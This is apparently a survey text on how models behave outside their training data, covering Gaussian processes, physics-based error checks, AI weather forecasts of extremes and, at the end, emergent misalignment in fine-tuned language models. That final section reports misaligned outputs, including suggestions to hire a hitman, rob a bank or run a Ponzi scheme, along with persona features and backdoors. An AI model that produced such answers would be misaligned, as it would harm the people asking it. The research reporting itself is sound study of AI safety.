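How far a point is from the data depends on the prior. Under the squared-exponential prior, x = 3 is so far from the measurement at x = 1 that almost all of the original uncertainty remains. Under the periodic prior, x = 3 is effectively the same point as x = 1, so the prediction is uncertain at x = 2 even though x = 2 is nearer to the measurement. Under the line prior, one measurement fixes the slope, so no point counts as far away.

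The example also limits the argument that Bayesian uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate. With the line prior, it vanishes after a single measurement. But with the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), which allows rougher functions, the variance one unit beyond the last measurement is 0.86 however many noiseless measurements lie further inside the range. Uncertainty outside the range disappears only if, under the prior, data inside the range determine the function outside it. The networks Li and colleagues tested may well have such a prior, but not every Bayesian model does.

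### Distant points with known answers

Rocha and colleagues give an example where recovering a law changes which points count as far from the training data. Their target was sin(x² + y²), which depends only on u = x² + y², the squared distance from the centre. They trained on 1,200 points in a quarter ring between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, so u ran from 1 to 4.84. They tested on points in the same quarter between 2.2 and 4 from the centre, where u runs from 4.84 to 16.

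The sine repeats whenever u grows by 2π, or about 6.28. A test point with u = 8 therefore has the same value as a point with u = 1.72, which lies inside the training range. Every u from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16 also has a match in the training range. These two bands make up 56.2% of the test range, and 56.3% of the sampled test points fell inside them. Someone who knows the law could work out the values at those points from the training data.

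A program that searched for formulas, given the raw coordinates and a set of operations, recovered the law from the training data alone. Its error in the two bands was about 10^(−16), which is rounding error.

An ensemble of six networks had an average error of 4.4 in the bands and 4.2 at the other test points, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. The disagreement among the networks was less than a quarter of their error in both places. Disagreement and distance to the nearest training point both tended to rank the test points backwards, because both were larger in the bands, where the answers were available, than outside them. The distance averaged 1.16 in the bands and 0.82 elsewhere. If we pick one test point inside the bands and one outside, the inside point is farther from the training data 69% of the time and has more ensemble disagreement 67% of the time.

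The backward ranking is partly an accident of the test range. The first stretch beyond the training data, from u = 4.84 to 7.28, lies outside the bands, so all the nearest test points are undetermined. If the test had covered only u from 7.28 to 13.57, the determined points would have been nearer, and ranking by distance would have been correct. The experiment does show that distance carries no information about where a law repeats. The 56.3% figure also counts only what the repetition determines, although someone who trusts the entire formula can calculate the value at every test point.

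### Checking predictions against physics

Most laws in engineering are already known and do not have to be learned from data, so a user can check whether a prediction obeys them without knowing the correct answer.

The simplest check uses a conservation law. Suppose a model predicts that 10 litres of water per second flow into a closed pipe junction and 8 flow out. Inflow must equal outflow, so at least one prediction is wrong by 1 litre per second or more. Predictions can also pass this check and still be wrong. If the model predicts 8 in and 8 out, the true flow might be 12.

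A second check is to compute the equation residual, which measures how far a prediction violates the governing equation. Training physics-informed networks penalises the same quantity. For the decay equation dy/dt = −y, the residual is dy/dt + y. If the true solution starts at 1, the prediction y = 2e^(−t), which starts at 2, is wrong by 100% even though its residual is zero at all times. The check therefore has to include initial and boundary conditions too.

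Even with those included, a prediction can have a small residual and a large error. For example, the equations a = 1 and 0.001b = 0.001 have the solution a = 1, b = 1. The prediction a = 1, b = 2 has a residual of 0.001 and an error of 1, while a = 1.01, b = 1 has a residual of 0.01 and an error of only 0.01. Mathematicians call such a system ill-conditioned. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that minimising the residual is least reliable in these systems.

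To turn a residual into a limit on the error, the user needs a further fact about the equation, a stability inequality, as *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) explains. For linear equations it has the form

error ≤ C × residual

where C is the most that the equation can magnify a residual. In the example C is 1,000, so a residual of 0.001 guarantees only that the error is at most 1.

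Large residuals can also mislead. In *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to solve diffusion equations and tested them on a shifted set of problems. One network's predictions had an average error of 17%, but their residual was 7.4 times that of predicting zero everywhere, which has an error of 100%. A residual depends on how sharply a prediction bends, so small ripples can make it large.

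### How well a residual tracks error

Whether residuals are useful in practice therefore has to be measured. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, did this for networks that predict airflow around a wing section. Their residual combines conservation of mass, the balance of forces on the air, and the conditions at the wing's surface and far from it. They knew that it could fail, because a prediction of undisturbed wind, as if the wing weren't there, satisfies the flow equations almost perfectly.

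The table gives the rank correlation between the residual and the true error.

| Network | Test conditions | Correlation of residual with error |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger network | Familiar | 0.61 |
| Weaker network | Familiar | 0.40 |
| Weaker network | Unseen Reynolds numbers | 0.75 |
| Weaker network | Unseen angles of the wing to the wind | 0.31 |

With the stronger network, the residual helped choose which predictions to refuse. Refusing the 10% with the worst residuals gave about 67% of the improvement in average error possible from refusing the 10% with the largest true errors. A score that combined the residual with the disagreement among five networks gave about 91%. Both figures come from familiar conditions. The difference between 0.75 and 0.31 shows that a residual that works well under one kind of shift may be a weak guide under another.

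The weaker network's training included a physics penalty that directly reduced the residual. When Jabbary and Ghanavati removed the penalty, the correlation under familiar conditions rose from 0.40 to 0.61. A quantity that training has reduced may be less informative as a check afterwards, so a buyer should ask whether the model was trained to reduce it.

The residual was better for identifying bad predictions than for locating the errors within them. Across the points of a single predicted flow, its rank correlation with the error was only about 0.2. It was also a poor target for corrections. When a second network corrected the predictions step by step, the average squared error in one component of the velocity fell from 3.9 to 2.6, while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62. One reason is that even the reference solutions have a nonzero residual, because the check uses a coarse grid and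 leaves out part of the turbulence term.

*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses residuals to produce error bars with a statistical guarantee, without needing known solutions. However, the guarantee covers only the size of the residual, not the distance from the true solution.

A related check, which needs no equation, is to compare one long simulated step with two steps of half the length, which should end in the same place. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) treats a large difference between the two results as a warning. Over 54 combinations of environment, step length and shift, this identified the predictions that had large errors with a median AUROC of 0.76. The worst result, 0.44, came from balls bouncing in a box with very unfamiliar bounciness and gravity. The errors there came from miscounted collisions with the walls, which changing the step length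 did not reveal.

### Dimensionless numbers

Physics can also show that an input is unfamiliar before the model makes any prediction. The behaviour of a flow depends less on speed or size separately than on certain combinations of them that have no units. The best known is the Reynolds number,

Re = U × L / ν

where U is the speed, L is the size of the object and ν is the viscosity of the fluid divided by its density. It compares the fluid's inertia with its internal friction. As *A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning* (2025) notes, this one number captures the transition from smooth to turbulent flow.

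Suppose an engineer has trained a model on half-metre wings at 60 metres per second and two-metre wings at 20. Air has a kinematic viscosity of about 0.000015 square metres per second, so the Reynolds numbers are 2 million and 2.7 million. For a two-metre wing at 60 metres per second, the size and speed both occur in the training data, but the Reynolds number is 8 million, three times the highest training value. Conversely, a one-metre wing at 35 metres per second matches none of the training cases, but its Reynolds number of 2.3 million lies between the two training values. *Machine learning in fluid dynamics* (2025) notes more generally that apparent extrapolation is often interpolation in better-chosen coordinates.

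Models can make large errors outside their training range. In *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026), the Reynolds number changed by a factor of ten between training and testing, and even the best method had an error of about 35%.

The check works only if the list includes every number that matters. A ten-centimetre wing at 300 metres per second has a Reynolds number of 2 million, which looks familiar. But it moves at almost nine tenths of the speed of sound, where the air compresses noticeably, so the engineer also has to check the Mach number, the ratio of the wing's speed to the speed of sound.

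### When the prior is wrong

All of these methods can mislead when their assumptions are wrong. A check for conserved energy would flag a correct prediction that a real pendulum slows down. An explicit prior can also make a model more confident in a wrong prediction than an ensemble would be. The Gaussian process with the line prior predicts 3 at x = 3 with zero uncertainty, even if the true function levels off. Its variance formula does not include the measured value y, so even a very surprising measurement would leave the stated uncertainty unchanged.

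Before relying on a model's stated uncertainty, users can check whether its assumption fits the training data and whether it clearly beats rival assumptions. Either check alone can mislead. Rocha and colleagues repeated their formula search after removing sine from the allowed operations, so the search could not find the correct law. The best remaining formula beat its rivals by 64 points on a scale where a 27-point lead makes a formula more probable than all the others combined. But its squared error on the training data was about ten thousand times what noise could explain, which showed that the formula was wrong.

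A close fit to the training data can be just as misleading without a comparison. In the same experiment, networks built from sine units fitted the training data 6 to 116 times more closely than a ReLU network did. But at unseen distances their error was 1.1 to 1.3, which is worse than always predicting 0, and the network with the closest fit had one of the largest errors.

Both checks are easy to carry out for the Gaussian processes above. Suppose the measurement at x = 1 is 1, a second measurement at x = 2 is 0.6, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability density of this pair of values is 0.12 under the squared-exponential prior, 0.087 under the periodic prior and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ under the line prior. The second measurement therefore rules out the line prior, even though its predictions showed no uncertainty anywhere.

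The other two priors fit almost equally well, with a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. At x = 3, the squared-exponential prior predicts 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.74, and the periodic prior predicts 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A measurement at x = 3 would probably decide between them. Without one, or an independent reason to believe the process repeats, a user should treat the value at x = 3 as unknown and ignore the periodic prior's small standard deviation.

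## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasts can always be checked against observations, usually within days. Physics-based and learned models forecast the same weather, and a warming climate keeps breaking records, so forecasters can test both kinds of model on an unusually large set of conditions that are absent from local history.

### Two ways to compute a forecast

A numerical model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell. It uses equations for the motion, heat and moisture of air to compute how fast each quantity is changing, updates the values to a few minutes later, and repeats. A learned model starts from a similar estimate but contains no such equations. FourCastNet, one of the first, takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and returns their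 values six hours later, then uses its own output to forecast the next six hours. Like most learned models, it learned from decades of data in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical model. Once trained, learned models can run tens of thousands of times faster than numerical models.

### Training without strong storms

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

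- The full set.
- A set without any moment at which the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the five-step hurricane scale.
- A set of the same size that lost random moments instead and kept all the strong cyclones.
- Two sets that lost strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific.

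They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts by networks trained on the full and randomly reduced sets reached pressures below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and their predicted pressures stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, when these networks started from a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken, and nothing in their output indicated a problem.

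The same networks forecast global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did, so a buyer comparing average scores would have had no reason to reject them.

The networks' training data still included low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped much more. The networks whose training data lacked only one basin's strong cyclones forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa.

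Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the pressure difference that pulls air towards a cyclone's centre should balance the effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the cyclone's centre, V the wind speed, and f a number that depends on latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. A residual check based on this balance would therefore not have distinguished the networks that could forecast Category 5 storms from those that couldn't.

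The experiment covers one early model and one type of event. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a contrary result for rainfall. Its generative model, StormGen, was trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows in the data, including Hurricane Harvey, yet it generated storms more extreme than those it was trained on. However, the researchers had set StormGen to produce extreme storms, and generating possible extremes is a different task from forecasting which storm will become extreme.

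### Dubai and translocation

The result across ocean basins suggests that a global model can use strong events in one region to forecast similar events in another. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) call this translocation in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. They reserve "extrapolation" for the narrower case in which a model predicts an unprecedented event from weaker ones at the same place.

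One example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the learned models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm, but a third, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) found that its physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the event doesn't favour either kind of model.

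The training data contained many storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that were of the same type as the Dubai storm and brought as much rain or more. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on data in which they had capped the rain from those storms at 30 mm per 12 hours but left the Dubai data unchanged. The forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the large-scale weather pattern correctly and its global scores hardly changed.

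This is good evidence that GraphCast used the distant storms, but weaker evidence that it could not extrapolate. The altered data contained false examples in which such storms never brought more than 30 mm, so even a model able to extrapolate might have learned that limit. The FourCastNet experiment is a cleaner test because it removed storms instead of altering them. GraphCast also underestimated very heavy rain that was within the range of its training data. For five storms in 2020–2023 that brought 90 mm or more, it forecast between 30 and 60 mm five days ahead, although it had trained on a similar storm with 126 mm. Part of the reason is that learned models tend to smooth out small-scale detail.

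Dubai's rain was heavier than any in the local record, but comparable rain had fallen elsewhere in the world. A local record can therefore resemble events in a global model's training data, much as the second cycle of a wave resembled the first for a network that received sines and cosines as inputs.

### Records at individual places

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested many more events, using local records. They defined the records as the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land location and calendar month. In 2020, 162,751 observations broke a heat record, 32,991 a cold record and 53,345 a wind record. One heatwave can account for many broken heat records because it covers many locations. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with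 HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

Over all days, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but for record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, especially short ones. The learned models forecast too few records. They also underestimated temperatures during heat records, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

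*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) dispute that conclusion. They point out that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The best forecast by squared error is 40, which is 2 degrees too low whenever the record is broken. With a wider range of outcomes, the shortfall grows as we select more extreme days, so a growing shortfall does not prove that there is a cap.

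This argument does not explain why HRES did better, though. In the same example, a simulation that gives 38 or 42 at random has an average squared error of 8 on the 42-degree days, while the constant forecast of 40 has an error of 4. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information or a tendency to run warm.

The results also depend on which reference data the forecasts are scored against. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models beat HRES when the forecasts were scored against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when they were scored against ECMWF's operational estimate. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference, so the original finding is better supported for wind.

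### Ensembles beyond the record

An ensemble forecast gives a range of outcomes instead of one. ECMWF produces its physical ensemble by running a numerical model 50 times with small variations, and newer learned models can also generate ensembles. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared forecasts from four learned ensembles with those from the physical ensemble for land areas in 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind records two days ahead, three learned ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than the physical ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, scored 29% worse.

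The advantage on heat increased with distance beyond the old records, reaching 55% to 62% at two standard deviations past them. But only 28 observations were that extreme, and the gain came mainly from avoiding false alarms, since the physical ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 observations, the learned ensemble WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physical ensemble by a related score.

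Wessel and colleagues counted how often a heat record exceeded the forecasts of every member of an ensemble. The physical ensemble missed 39% to 45% of records in this way, depending on lead time, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction, fitted to two years of past forecasts, reduced the physical ensemble's share to 9% to 16%. On scores that also counted false alarms, the corrected physical ensemble still did worse than the learned ensembles.

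These results used ECMWF's operational estimate as the truth. In 2022 it contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned ensembles did not consistently beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 forecast records 10% to 19% better than the physical ensemble and GenCast 7% to 16% better.

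Learned models can forecast heat beyond local records, sometimes better than physics-based models. But neither study separates conditions that were new only locally from those that were new worldwide. Translocation could explain much of the success, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

### Where cyclone forecasts have improved

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the places where the storm went, excluding storms that appeared in too few ensemble members.

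| Years | Learned model | Storms it located better than the physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% of 106 |
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% of 106 |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 78% of 41 |
| 2025 | FGN | about 90% of 41 |

In 2025, FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. But both FGN and GenCast forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physical ensemble's average stayed within 10% of the reference.

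FGN and GenCast mostly preserved the expected link between stronger winds and lower pressures. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. This test is less demanding than the balance equation that FourCastNet violated, because a model can pass it with winds that are far too weak for the pressure. Halving every wind speed, for example, would leave the rank correlation unchanged.

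Learned weather models underestimate cyclone winds partly because the grid of their training data, ERA5, is too coarse to capture a cyclone's true peak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model whose training also included records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Three days ahead, its average wind speed error was 3.75 knots (7 km/h) lower than that of HAFS, a detailed American physics-based hurricane model. Five days ahead, its average position error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

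Better examples can thus reduce a weakness that looked like a general failure on extremes. But these newer models were trained on data that include strong cyclones, and none of the tests repeats the experiment of removing those cyclones from the training data. The tests therefore do not show that a learned model can forecast strong cyclones after training only on weak ones.

### Fitted parts in physical models, and hybrids

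Physics-based models contain fitted approximations too. Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than the grid cells, so modellers represent their effects with simplified formulas, called parametrisations, and tune the constants to match observations. Under the rule that Rocha and colleagues propose, the limits of these formulas also limit the forecast. The equations of motion still apply when a record is broken, but a tuned formula may be less accurate outside the conditions used to tune it. HRES itself slightly underestimated the most extreme heat and wind records.

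*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models depend on physics-based numerical models, which help produce their training data and usually their starting conditions. A decline in numerical modelling would therefore harm both kinds of model.

Hybrid systems combine learned and physical models. According to McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, a comparison project of the world's weather services, the main method is to pull a physical model's large-scale pattern towards a learned forecast while the physical model computes the local detail. This combines the learned model's skill several days ahead with realistic local extremes, which learned models tend to smooth away. Another method gives a regional physical model learned forecasts of the conditions at its edges. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction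 Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites a case from the North China floods of July 2023 in which this second method extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days, a large gain but from a single event.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a learned model only to guide 400 simulations of a simplified physical climate model. At intervals, the fast learned model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave, and the program copied those, stopped others, and adjusted the probabilities to compensate. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations gave accurate frequencies only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years. On its own, the learned model gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected every few decades.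 When it is used as a guide, its errors make the search less efficient, but the physical model still produces the heatwaves. These results do not establish whether the physical model's rare heatwaves match those in the real world.

### Choosing a model for a given event

A forecaster can first check whether the training data contain an equally strong event with the same physical cause, anywhere in the world. If so, a local record is no reason to reject a learned forecast. For example, when London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast in the physical ensemble issued 36 hours earlier, but the learned ensembles, especially GenCast, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

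The choice of model also depends on the quantity being forecast. Recent evidence favours learned ensembles for a cyclone's path. For its peak winds, a detailed physical model or a learned model trained on observed storms is a better choice than a learned model trained only on coarse global data.

A weighted average of several models' forecasts is often the best choice. The US National Hurricane Center already averages several models, and Alet and colleagues found that adding WeatherNext Cyclones reduced the average's errors by about 28% for position and 6% for wind speed. At long lead times, the centre's existing average forecast wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone. Averaging helps most when models make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tended to fail on the same record-breaking events, so agreement among them is weaker evidence for a forecast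 than agreement between a learned model and a physical one.

The hardest case is a storm that may become stronger than any of its kind in the training data, from any region. None of the studies above directly compares learned and physical models on such storms alone. The FourCastNet experiment suggests that a learned model would forecast too weak a storm, with no sign that the forecast was wrong. If a physical model forecasts a Category 5 cyclone and a learned model forecasts a Category 3, the forecaster should not treat the learned forecast as reassurance.

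## How fine-tuned language models generalise beyond their examples

A weather model that extrapolates badly may underestimate a storm's strength. A system that plays a game or answers questions can behave wrongly when it extrapolates badly. Its training examples fit several ways of behaving, and its inductive biases determine which one it learns.

### The coin at the end of the level

An early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained by trial and error starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is normally at the right end, so in training an agent that aims for the coin gets the same rewards as one that aims for the right end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separated the two goals by moving the coin to random places. The trained agent could still get past enemies and obstacles,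 but it tended to miss the coin and continue to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the end also collects any coin in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

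### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuned language models can generalise in equally unintended ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, GPT-4o hardly ever wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. For example, it suggested that a woman fed up with her husband could hire a hitman. The rate of harmful answers was 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

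Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, so flawed code alone doesn't explain it. The original examples fit at least three behaviours: putting flaws in code, harming people who ask for code, and being a generally malicious assistant. An educational purpose gives the flaws an innocent explanation, so those examples don't suggest malice.

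In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and extended the finding to models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

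Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the examples are harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced misalignment by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues also report that narrow training data can change a model's behaviour broadly, even when each example is innocuous on its own.

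Most of these studies use another language model to score a model's answers to a small set of questions, so the exact rates depend on the questions and the judge. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test questions explain the misalignment in the other models. Models with nearly the same score on the usual eight questions could misbehave in very different ways.

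### Why the broad behaviour is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice rarely learns to give bad medical advice while otherwise staying the same, and Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding that narrow harmful training moves a model more easily towards general misalignment than towards misbehaviour in one field. According to the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a generally misaligned model also consistently reaches a lower training error on the narrow task than a narrowly misaligned one. Training that only reduces this error will therefore tend to produce general misalignment. This resembles the simplicity bias of smaller networks, since "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice, but only about medicine".

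Which rule is simpler for a model depends on what it has already learned. Wang and colleagues looked for the relevant knowledge with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal signals into separate features. They selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million features that had become most active after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see its effect. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The most influential responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

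Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many personas in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes a villainous persona more active because this raises the probability of those answers, and the persona's other habits then appear too. In one experiment, they gave a model no bad answers to copy, only a score that rewarded incorrect ones, and it also became broadly misaligned. That would be surprising if the model had to learn the broader behaviour from scratch.

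In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the likely sources of persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Askin and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining more directly, using an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, one labelled "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained small models on different proportions of the two and then trained them all to give the aligned answer. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. On the hardest task, the rate at which misalignment spread to other domains rose from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned share of pretraining increased from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining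 data can thus change how far misalignment spreads after the same fine-tuning, at least for tasks that the model has not learned well.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average fine-tuning question in the original model's internal signals. The fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to questions that were closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Prompting a model to act evil did not produce this pattern.

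Training on datasets rewritten as code, for instance by turning medical advice into small computer functions, caused much less misalignment than training on the same content in advice format, with an average difference of 52.5%. Changing the format of numbers similarly influenced which curve TimesFM followed.

These results are hard to reconcile with a complete switch to an evil persona, but they are compatible with a persona that fine-tuning strengthens more for some questions than for others. The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so it overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Domingues and colleagues consider the explanation still open because each account is based on different models and data.

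### Outside which training data?

A question about marriage is clearly outside a fine-tuning set of Python code. Domingues and colleagues could check this for their test by sorting the questions into 15 subjects and removing those that matched the fine-tuning subject. But the pretraining data surely contain a great deal about marriage, including some text that involves hitmen, so the misaligned answer may be quite ordinary relative to the pretraining data even though it is new relative to the fine-tuning data.

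It is much harder to show that a question is outside everything a model has read. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tried to make this possible by training a language model only on text from before 1931. Anything later should be new to it, including computer programming, yet it could write some correct Python functions after seeing a few examples. However, the date filter let some later text through, as can happen when a 1925 book comes in a 1960 edition with a new preface. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that this included information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

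Most language models have no such cutoff, and if the developer doesn't publish the pretraining data, users can't check whether it contains anything similar to a given question. A good answer to a question that seems new may then mean that the model generalises well, or only that it was trained on something similar. Vetter and colleagues could search for the sources of villainous features because they used a public corpus.

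### How far a behaviour spreads

Askin and colleagues separated the subject of a request from the task by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more easily to another subject than to another task. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine is more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad medical summaries. Tests that vary only the subject could therefore mislead researchers about how the model handles other tasks.

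Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity in how much spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one field and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in other fields. They then converted each rate into a position z on the standard bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of fields, the results lay close to one straight line:

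z outside = α + β × z inside

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe answers 84% of the time in the training field then gives them 62% of the time in the other field. If gentler training lowers the rate in the training field to 50%, the unwanted spread to the other field falls to 31%, but only because the model has learned less of what it was taught.

Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, moved models along the line but hardly changed its slope. The line also helped predict the behaviour of models that had not been used to fit it. These predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery, but only 67% for unsafe answers. Flattery spread almost completely, occurring at about the same rate in new fields as in the training field.

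### Steering the choice

The most direct remedy is to add examples that distinguish the intended behaviour from alternatives that also fit the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) did this for CoinRun by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The agent then learned to reach coins anywhere in the level, even far outside that range.

For language models, correct answers can play the same role. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was bad, but with code it appeared only once 75% was insecure. They also repaired an already misaligned model. About 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score close to zero, and the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%.

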